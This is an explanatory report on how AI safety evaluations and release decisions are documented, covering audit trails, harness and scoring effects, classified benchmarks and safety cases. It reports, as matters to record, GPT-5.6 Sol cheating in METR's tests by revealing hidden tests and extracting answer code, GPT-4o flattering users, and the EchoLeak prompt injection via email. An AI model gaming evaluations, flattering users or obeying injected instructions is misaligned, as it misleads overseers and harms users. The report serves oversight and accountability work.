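# Audit trails and review records in AI oversight, and the problem of classified evaluation results

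## What an AI safety review record is and who relies on it

An AI safety review record is a written account of the checks that a developer, and sometimes a government, makes before an AI model is released, and of the decision that follows. It matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the most capable level of their time. Before releasing one, the developer tests whether it can, for instance, break into computer networks or help a novice make a biological weapon. A committee or an executive then decides whether to release, restrict or withhold it. Most people with a stake in that decision aren't present when it is made, so they depend on the record, and often they can see only part of it. For some American models, even the benchmark is secret, because Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a voluntary review against a classified benchmark.

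### An imagined release

Suppose a company finishes a new model in January. Its testers spend three weeks trying to find out whether it can discover and exploit software flaws. In February a release committee reads their summary, asks for one more safeguard and approves the model, which goes on sale the same month. In August criminals use it to break into a hospital group's network, and the hospitals cancel a week of operations. An investigator now has to establish what the company knew in February and whether its decision was reasonable.

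| What the investigator needs to know | Where the answer should be |
|---|---|
| Which exact version of the model did the testers examine? | Evaluation record |
| Which harness did they use (the software around the model during a test, with its tools, memory handling and limits on attempts)? | Evaluation record |
| How hard did they try to draw out the most the model can do (the effort known as elicitation)? | Evaluation record |
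| What were the scores, and which weaknesses in the tests did the testers already know about? | Evaluation record and supporting data |
| What level of ability would have stopped the release? | Decision record |
| Who approved the release, what had they read, and did anybody object? | Decision record |
| Did the company add the extra safeguard, and did anyone weaken it later? | Later changes in the review record |
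| Which version was running in August, and what did the attackers ask it to do? | Operating logs of the product |
| What had the company told its customers and the public? | System card |

Questions about versions and changes can be hard to answer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recount the case and recommend that developers keep a change log for every model version, covering the training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding software.

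Outsiders have less information to work with. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. Public advisories described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could only sketch possible causes from them. They argue that a proper diagnosis would require the assistant's activity logs, its reasoning traces and the change log for Microsoft's patch.

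*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes two invented cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a health system's note-writing assistant, in which problems emerge months after launch. In both, reviewers need to know which version was in use, how staff had configured it and who had approved it. The researchers expect these details to be scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Because the cases are invented, that expectation is an informed judgement about common practice rather than a survey finding.

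### The documents and their names

An *audit trail* is a dated, ordered record of actions and decisions from which a later reader can reconstruct what happened and who did it. Computer security uses the term more narrowly. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies it to records of who used a computer system and of the activities around a security-relevant event. Ojewale and colleagues widen the term for AI by giving human decisions the same standing as machine events. Their trail includes approvals and waivers of requirements, with the reasons for each, alongside the related test or training run. A safety review needs this wider sense because the hospital investigator cares more about who approved the model than about which account opened a file.

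The *review record* is the whole file on a model's safety review, with its evaluation records, decision record, supporting data and later changes. An *evaluation record* describes how testers ran one test, what they ran it on, and the result. The *decision record* covers the choice to release, restrict or withhold the model, and should state who made that choice, on what evidence and against what standard. An audit trail links these records with dates and names, so a reader can tell, for example, whether the committee saw the final scores before or after it voted.

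A *system card* is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Ojewale and colleagues count system cards among the documents that staff often compile by hand from internal notes and that describe a model at one release point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information of this kind rarely gives readers the precise conditions of a test, or a way to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A system card is best read as an interested party's summary of the review record. In the imagined case, it would be good evidence of what the company told the public in February, but weak evidence of what information the committee had.

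*Operating logs* are the records a deployed product generates as people use it. They fit NIST's definition of an *audit log*, a chronological record of system activities. The investigator could recover the attackers' requests in August from these logs, but nothing about the committee's meeting. Companies may also not keep them for long. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored no such data by default. A company that relies on its logs to explain a release may find six months later that the first weeks are gone. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the EU's AI Act also treats the two kinds of record separately, with one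 article on automatic event recording for high-risk systems and another on technical documentation.

### Accountability and repeatability

People consult a review record either to hold someone to account or to run the check again, and they need different contents for each.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) defines accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. It adds that an algorithm cannot be held accountable, but the organisation that designs and deploys it can. A review record therefore has to connect an outcome to people by showing who decided, what they knew and what standard they applied. If a committee approves a model that later causes harm, only dated evidence can show whether it made an honest mistake because a test missed the danger, or knew of the danger and took the gamble. The standard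 also needs a date, because a threshold written after the score came in proves very little.

Running the check again takes another kind of detail, such as software versions, random seeds and scoring rules, which few committee members would ever read. These details are needed for both repeatability and reproducibility, terms that the Association for Computing Machinery defines for research papers in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A result is repeatable when researchers can reliably repeat their own work, and reproducible when an independent group can obtain the same result. For a safety review, repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup, and reproducibility means that a different team gets a consistent result by working from the record. A company needs repeatability to trust its own numbers, and everyone else needs reproducibility to trust them too.

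A file can show who reviewed a result without giving enough detail to interpret it, or the reverse. Suppose the minutes name every committee member and report a score of 12 per cent on a hacking test, but omit how many attempts the model had at each task. Readers cannot tell whether 12 per cent was close to the best the model could do or the result of a half-hearted test. Conversely, an outside team with the complete code and settings might reproduce the score exactly and still not learn whether anyone on the committee had seen it.

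### From company accounts to AI models

Financial auditors faced a similar problem when accounting moved onto computers. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1950s auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act spurred companies to build internal controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required more attention to financial reporting and fraud.

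Auditors must also document their own work. *AS 1215*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, requires the file to show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. The file must also contain enough for an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, their results and the conclusions. The version printed in the Federal Register (2004) already included this test, and the PCAOB's background notes trace it to the US General Accounting Office's standard for government audits. The test needs little change to apply to AI. An evaluation record is good enough when an experienced tester who had no part in the work can follow what the original testers did and why they reached their conclusions.

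Raji and colleagues brought this tradition to AI in January 2020. They proposed that a company's own staff audit a system before launch, in five stages from scoping to reflection. They borrowed the design history file from medical device makers, who use it to document every stage of design, review and change. Their algorithmic version would collect the documents from all five stages to allow "the reconstruction of key decisions and events" in development. The worked examples were a child-abuse screening tool and a photo booth that detects smiles, both judged against the company's own ethical principles, so the proposal did not deal with dangerous abilities in frontier models. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. Outside auditors, by contrast, lacked access because companies often protected training data and intermediate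 models as trade secrets.

Three months later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) started from the position of an outsider who cannot test a company's promises. They urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and argument. Audit trails were one of ten mechanisms they recommended. They wrote that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps from defining a problem to operating the product, whereas commercial aircraft carry flight data recorders. They wanted standards bodies to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI.

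The field still uses the vocabulary of both papers. Their complaint about access still applied in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

### Who reads the record

The developer writes most of the record, and its release committee, board and internal audit department, if it has one, are the first to read it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe governance-level audits that examine release gates, escalation routes and powers of override. Auditors can do much of this from interviews and documents, without access to the model. Gomez and colleagues warn that a company's oversight may look sound on paper while its technical controls fail, so someone also has to check the decision record against the evaluation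 records.

Government testers both read the record and add to it. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests before some releases. Each test should produce an evaluation record. An independent auditor, who does not answer to the people who made the decision, compares the company's claims with the underlying file.

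Legislators want to know whether the rules work across many releases, so they need records in a comparable form and rarely need the settings of a single test. A court considers one release and will look most closely at the decision record and its dates. Journalists and the public usually get the system card and whatever a tester or auditor chooses to publish. Customers and insurers often have no better access, although they may have money at stake.

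### Existence, access and publication

Arguments about transparency often confuse three conditions: that a record exists, that someone outside the company can read it, and that it is public. The February minutes may be complete and honest but sit on a company server where no outsider will read them. Or an auditor may read them under a non-disclosure agreement while the public sees nothing. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for audit reports, with full versions for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Published versions reach the widest audience but usually contain only an extract, and a polished system card does not prove that a full record exists.

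Outside reviewers' access to the record also varies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. An outside party can therefore review a report without reading the full record behind it. Anyone judging a release should first ask whether a record exists, because a company can give access to an existing record later but can reconstruct a missing one only from memory.

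Who could open a record to outsiders depends on why they cannot read it. *Classified* information is restricted by law to people with a security clearance because the government believes its disclosure could harm national security. A developer that holds classified material cannot release it on its own authority, and may not have seen all the classified material about its own model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an opinion article critical of the order, raises the possibility that developers' staff without a clearance will not know how their models scored.

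*Commercially confidential* material, such as the code of a harness or the details of a training method, belongs to a company that would lose an advantage if competitors saw it. The company can waive the protection or share the material under contract, and a court can often order the company to produce it under protective conditions. *Merely unpublished* material has no such protection and simply hasn't been released. Hickok cites news from June 2026 that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model assessments, and calls the result censorship. Even on that account, the assessments would be unpublished but not, for that reason alone, classified, so officials could resume publication without declassifying anything.

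Some withheld passages fit none of these descriptions neatly. As Brundage and colleagues note, developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publication could help an attacker. Such details may be neither commercially sensitive nor classified. The developer decides whether to withhold them, and the public has to take its word for the danger unless an independent reader sees the text. A single review record can hold a classified government score, confidential harness code and minutes that nobody has thought to publish. If the whole file has one label, such as "confidential", a reader cannot tell which parts need a clearance, which need the company's consent and which could be published if someone decided to do so.

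## Recording an evaluation so that others can repeat it

An evaluation record needs a lot of detail for a different team to reproduce the result, because a score depends on much more than the model. In a typical test, the harness gives the model a task, a grader marks the output, and a formula turns the marks into a single number. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes two evaluation programs that tested the same copy of LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. One scored it at 63.7 per cent and the other at 48.8 per cent. The programs worded the prompts differently and picked the answer out of the model's reply in different ways.

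### The model and the claim

An evaluation record should first give the exact model version, because developers often continue training a model under the same product name. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had at least two checkpoints (saved states of a model). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, attributed part of a public dispute about the model's hacking ability to the difference between them. Some of the people who thought it was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were citing tests of the earlier checkpoint, for which that view was reasonable. The later checkpoint was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Either side could cite a record that gave only the product name, because it wouldn't show which checkpoint was tested.

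Testers also need to list the safeguards that were active. A model that refuses dangerous requests can score zero on a weapons test even if it has the knowledge, and an attacker who gets past the refusals will have a more capable model than the score suggests. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, cites an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests than the version without them. It says developers should ideally test both versions, and the record should show which version produced each score.

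The record should next state the claim the test is meant to check and which scores would count for or against it. Suppose a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods is much easier than laboratory work. A low score is then strong evidence that the model can't guide a novice, but a high score proves little, and testers would need to follow it with harder tests. If the testers don't write this down, readers can cite the score as support for almost any claim.

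The testers should date these thresholds, just as a committee should date its release standard. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, includes a worked example whose evaluators admit that they set no minimum scores in advance. Their system averaged 0.92. With a minimum of 0.80 on every part of the test, it would have failed two parts, comparing methods and stating limitations. Someone who set the threshold afterwards could have required only an average of 0.90, and the system would have passed.

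### The test and its conditions

A benchmark's name often isn't enough to identify the task set. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave a score of 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as for the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44 per cent on the harder version and o1 scored 35, so o3's progress in a dangerous skill showed up only on that version. The record should therefore give the version, the answer format, the number of tasks and, if the testers used only some of the tasks, how they chose them.

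The harness can matter even more. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The headline scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

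| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, maximum and high. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points when both ran at maximum effort and 45 when both ran at high. Effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but hardly affected them in the other, so a record needs to include both the harness and the effort setting.

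TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, TNW included, overlooked the harness when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7 per cent. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness could change Sol's results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes the gain to the same two features, retained reasoning and compression.

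ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A safety review usually needs the second measurement, because attackers will use whatever features they can get.

Elicitation is easy to describe too vaguely, which makes a low score hard to interpret. "We used custom fine-tuning" could mean an afternoon's work or a month's. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the prompts, tools, sampling methods and any training data in enough detail for an outsider to judge the effort. They cite research in which single techniques raised a model's benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

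Outside testers may also lack the access to do better. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that a record could cite. They range from only querying the model, with minimal information about it, to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information.

The budget is the amount of time, money or computation that the testers allow for each task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how the budget can change a result. To keep results comparable over time, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed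 the cap. If the record omitted the cap, readers would think the model could not reliably solve the sixth task.

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model had. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time on a single attempt has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. "It solved the task" could therefore describe either an unreliable tool or one that is almost certain to work for an attacker who can keep trying. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and best scores to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

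### From transcripts to a score

A score is hard to interpret without its scoring rule. In June 2026, METR published its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated during the test. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

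METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because several of the long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The same runs can therefore give estimates from about a day and a half of skilled work to nearly seven 40-hour weeks, depending on how these attempts are counted.

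Each rule is open to doubt. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it properly, and for a reviewer who worries about hacking, exploiting the test environment may itself be evidence of the ability in question. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and its test suite has few tasks of the relevant length. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR based its judgement that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A record that contained only "11.3 hours" would omit both the doubts about that figure and the evidence for METR's conclusion.

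Scoring rules can change an evaluation's result even when nobody suspects cheating. When Masters and colleagues changed the definition of a pass on the benchmark MLE-Bench but kept the outputs the same, the pass rate fell from 34.2 to 13.3 per cent. On another benchmark, changing the grader reversed the order of two leading models.

Exclusions are attempts that the testers leave out of the score, often because the software crashed. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed and 20 crash, the success rate is 30 per cent with the crashes included and 37.5 per cent without them. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported failed or skipped runs beside the main score. In 31 of the audit's entries, the software dropped failures without any visible count, so a reader of the score can't know that anything is missing.

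Raw transcripts let other people check the grading. A full transcript includes the prompts, the model's replies, its use of tools, the results, and how each attempt ended. Masters and colleagues reviewed the published transcripts of GAP, a study of tool safety, and found that 20.6 per cent of the responses it had certified as safe made forbidden tool calls. Someone with only the final scores could not have discovered this. Researchers can also use transcripts to answer questions that nobody asked at the time, such as whether a model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

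Departures from the plan belong in the record, even sensible ones. Testers may drop a broken task, extend a time limit or adopt a new rule for cheating after they see what the model did. If they don't date and explain the change, readers can't rule out that they made it for its effect on the score. With METR's data, the choice of cheating rule would have changed the score by more than 250 hours.

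### Comparing 3 out of 10 with 6 out of 10

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to be sure that the success rate doubled.

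A Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates that would fit a small number of attempts. It works better here than the simplest textbook formula, which gives an interval of zero width when every attempt fails. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

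For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the centre is 35.6 per cent and the margin is 24.8 points, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 in 10, the centre is 57.2 per cent and the margin is 26.0 points, so the interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. Even 0 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28 per cent. A release committee should remember this when it reads that a model failed every attempt.

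The two intervals overlap a good deal, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so a direct test is better. By Fisher's exact test, if the two checkpoints had the same success rate, nine successes would split at least this unevenly between two sets of ten attempts about 37 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint. Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint hadn't completed that range at all.

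The arithmetic also assumes that only the model changed. To support that assumption, the record would have to identify both checkpoints and their safeguards, and show that both tests used the same range build, harness, prompts, starting access, token budget and definition of success. Testers should also record whether they planned ten attempts from the start and whether they discarded any. AISI has published some of this information, including a budget of up to 100 million tokens and a warning that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But its May post identifies the second version only as a "newer checkpoint", which isn't enough for another team to request the same one from Anthropic.

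The interval measures only chance variation between repeated attempts on this cyber range. It doesn't measure how well the model would do against another network, and AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### How much developers report

STREAM, published in August 2025, turns many of these fields into 28 criteria. They cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, performance, comparison scores, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum standard worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the developer's own report, so that readers have the evidence in one place. A developer that leaves out a hazardous detail can still get credit if it shows the detail to an independent party that vouches for it. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so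 a developer could get full marks for carefully reporting a worthless test. Its first version applies to benchmarks and doesn't fully cover red-teaming exercises or studies of how much a model helps human volunteers.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria in their comparison. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the remaining seven. None of the reports included example questions, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

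The reports did worse on individual tests. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19 for any test. It also left out the scores of human experts, so its chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Geminis. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

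The sample is small and fairly old, consisting of three reports that all came out before STREAM. The researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so ordinary practice was probably worse. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they tried to limit bias by having two people score most of the tests separately and by inviting the companies to object.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, a much larger but shallower sample. It grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5 per cent of these lacked at least one basic setting that a second team would need to repeat the evaluation. For tests in which models act over many steps, every result lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the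 same model and benchmark, outsiders filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic fields on average and developers 0.0 per cent.

Much of this collection comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so it may miss settings that a developer described only in the text of a report. It is therefore better evidence of what readers can find than of what testers recorded. For 98.2 per cent of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5 per cent.

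More forms may not solve this. Reuel and colleagues note that developers haven't widely adopted documentation that staff must fill in by hand. Their system therefore draws on existing databases, but it can't recover a setting that nobody recorded. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, calls for studies of how much work documentation formats take and whether readers understand them.

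### When nobody can run the test again

Some results cannot be repeated even with a perfect record. A company may withdraw the model, or a government may restrict it. The Decoder noted in its coverage of METR's test of Sol that the US government was blocking Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Other tests depend on private material. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol and access to its raw reasoning, which an ordinary customer would probably not have. The developer can also change the software that serves a model without changing the model's name, so a later team may test something slightly different.

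Cost also makes evaluations hard to repeat. Running Astra at maximum effort on one set of ARC-AGI-3 games cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of frontier evaluations has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They conclude that if testers don't keep the transcripts from such an expensive test, the evidence is in practice lost.

With the transcripts and the grading code, a second team can at least grade the same attempts again. Regrading can expose a wrong answer key, an undisclosed exclusion or a disputed rule about cheating, but it can't show whether the model would have done better with more tokens or a better harness. To let others test that later, a developer could store the withdrawn model with the software that ran it, and let an auditor use it under supervision. Testers could also run an older, freely available model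 through the same test and keep its results. A later team that rebuilt the test could then rerun that model and compare the results to check its setup before drawing conclusions about a newer model.

When testers can't release everything, they can list what they removed and why. Masters and colleagues include such a list in their format, so readers know whether they have a full transcript, a redacted one or only a summary.

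### A model evaluation record

The example below is for the imagined company whose committee minutes gave only a score, 12 per cent, for a hacking test. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and people | Network intrusion test, 20 January to 6 February. Two in-house testers ran it. A colleague with no part in the work reviewed the file on 9 February. |
| Model version | Build 0117, frozen on 17 January. Note added on 24 February: the version on sale is the same build with one extra safeguard. |
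| Safeguards during the test | Refusal training on, output filter off. The model refused 4 of 250 attempts. |
| Claim and threshold | Claim: the model cannot break into a small, undefended company network without human help. Threshold, dated 12 January: a first-attempt score of 20% or more counts against the claim and triggers harder tests. |
| Task set | 50 tasks from version 2.1 of the company's private set, each with its own simulated network. No active defenders. |
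| Harness | In-house harness, version 4.3, with a command line, no internet access, and notes carried between steps. Full prompts and settings in the appendix. |
| Elicitation | Nine working days of prompt design on ten practice tasks outside the set. No fine-tuning. |
| Budget | 5 million tokens or four hours per attempt, whichever came first. 41 attempts reached a limit. |
| Attempts | Five per task, 250 in all. |
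| Scoring rule | Success means that the model retrieves a hidden file by breaking into the network. Finding the file through a fault in the test counts as failure. The main score is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt. |
| Result | First attempt: 6 of 50 tasks (12%). At least once in five attempts: 11 of 50 (22%). |
| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson intervals: 6–24% for the first attempt and 13–35% for five attempts. The first interval includes the 20% threshold, so the test does not settle the claim. |
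| Exclusions and cheating | Three other attempts crashed, and the testers reran them as the plan required. On two first attempts the model exploited a fault in the test. Counting those as successes would give 8 of 50 (16%). |
| Transcripts | All 253, including the crashes, with the grading code. Storage location and file hashes in the custody log. |
| Departures from the plan | The plan had 60 tasks, but ten would not start. The testers dropped them on 19 January, before any scoring. |
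| Repeat check | The reviewer reran ten tasks from this record alone and got the original first-attempt result on nine. |

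## Recording why a model was released

An evaluation record can be complete without explaining why the model was released. The imagined company's hacking test was inconclusive, yet the committee approved the model. Perhaps its members trusted the extra safeguard, thought criminals already had tools just as good, or wanted to launch before a competitor did. The score is consistent with all three reasons, but an investigator would judge them very differently.

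A release decision also depends on things that tests don't measure, such as who will be able to buy the model and how quickly the company could withdraw it. The decision record has to cover these and show how the committee got from the result to its approval.

### The entries in a decision record

The table below continues the imagined company's file, again with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
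|---|---|
| Result | First-attempt score of 12% (interval 6–24%). The model solved 22% of tasks at least once in five attempts. The committee read the testers' summary on 13 February. |
| Comparison with the threshold | 20% on first attempts, set on 12 January. The score is lower, but the interval includes 20%, so the result is inconclusive. |
| Safeguards relied on | Refusal training, the output filter, and a new monitor that suspends accounts attacking outside networks. In staged attacks on 18 February the monitor caught 44 of 50. |
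| Remaining risk | An attacker who keeps trying may succeed. The monitor missed six staged attacks, and company staff designed all 50. |
| Dissent | The head of security testing wanted harder tests first, which would have taken three weeks. The other four members thought the monitor made the delay unnecessary. |
| Decision-maker | M. Lindqvist, chief technology officer, approved the release on 20 February. The committee had recommended it by four votes to one. |
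| Conditions | The monitor stays on for all customers. For the first 90 days only verified businesses can buy access. |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, a weakened safeguard, a first-attempt score of 20% or more in any later test, or a confirmed break-in by a customer. |

The investigator in August could use almost every line. If the attackers kept retrying, the investigator can see that the company had known since February that five attempts nearly doubled the model's success rate. If somebody switched off the monitor in June, the product no longer met the conditions of its approval. The dissent entry shows that one member asked for harder tests and why the others refused, so the investigator can judge whether their reason was good.

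A threshold with a recorded date can still be set at the wrong level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the first version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, praises making deployment and development depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way", but criticizes OpenAI's thresholds as too high, perhaps fatally so. The committee therefore has to explain why it chose its threshold.

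The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as internet users will after release. On this view, a threshold should be set some way below the level that would cause real alarm, and the record should state the margin.

Companies also need to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider a release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company's staff had begun to use internally. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole task histories and then restored limited access. If a company lists such events beforehand, its staff don't have to argue, while customers are using the product, about whether a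 failure is serious enough to reopen the decision.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* sets out the argument that the decision-maker accepted. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest.

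*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to companies that build frontier models. These companies should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems don't pose an unacceptable risk. Deployment can be limited to certain users or tasks, so a safety case holds only for the use it describes. For example, an argument for selling a model to vetted security firms wouldn't justify letting anyone download it.

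A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The imagined company might claim that selling its model to businesses gives criminals no practical way to break into company networks. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- The model seldom breaks into even a small, undefended network without help. The evidence is the 12 per cent score, which is inconclusive.
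- The monitor suspends customers who attack outside networks. The evidence is the 44 staged attacks it caught, although real criminals may be more inventive than company staff.
- The monitor stays on for every customer. The evidence is the release condition and whatever checks the company makes that staff are following it.

This layout shows that the argument depends on the monitor, because the hacking score can't support the main claim by itself. If the monitor later misses half of all attacks, the company knows which part of the argument has failed and which approval it must reconsider. The decision record adds who accepted the argument, when, and over whose objections.

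The people who write a safety case often want the product released, so they may collect evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. A reviewer can reduce this danger by writing the best argument against release and putting it in the same file.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using the method for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour, which departs from what people intended.

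In its guidelines, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to predict. The guidelines concern training and appeared 25 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what information OpenAI's leaders had when they approved that model.

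### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's public account of the decision begins on 7 August 2026 with OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
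- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

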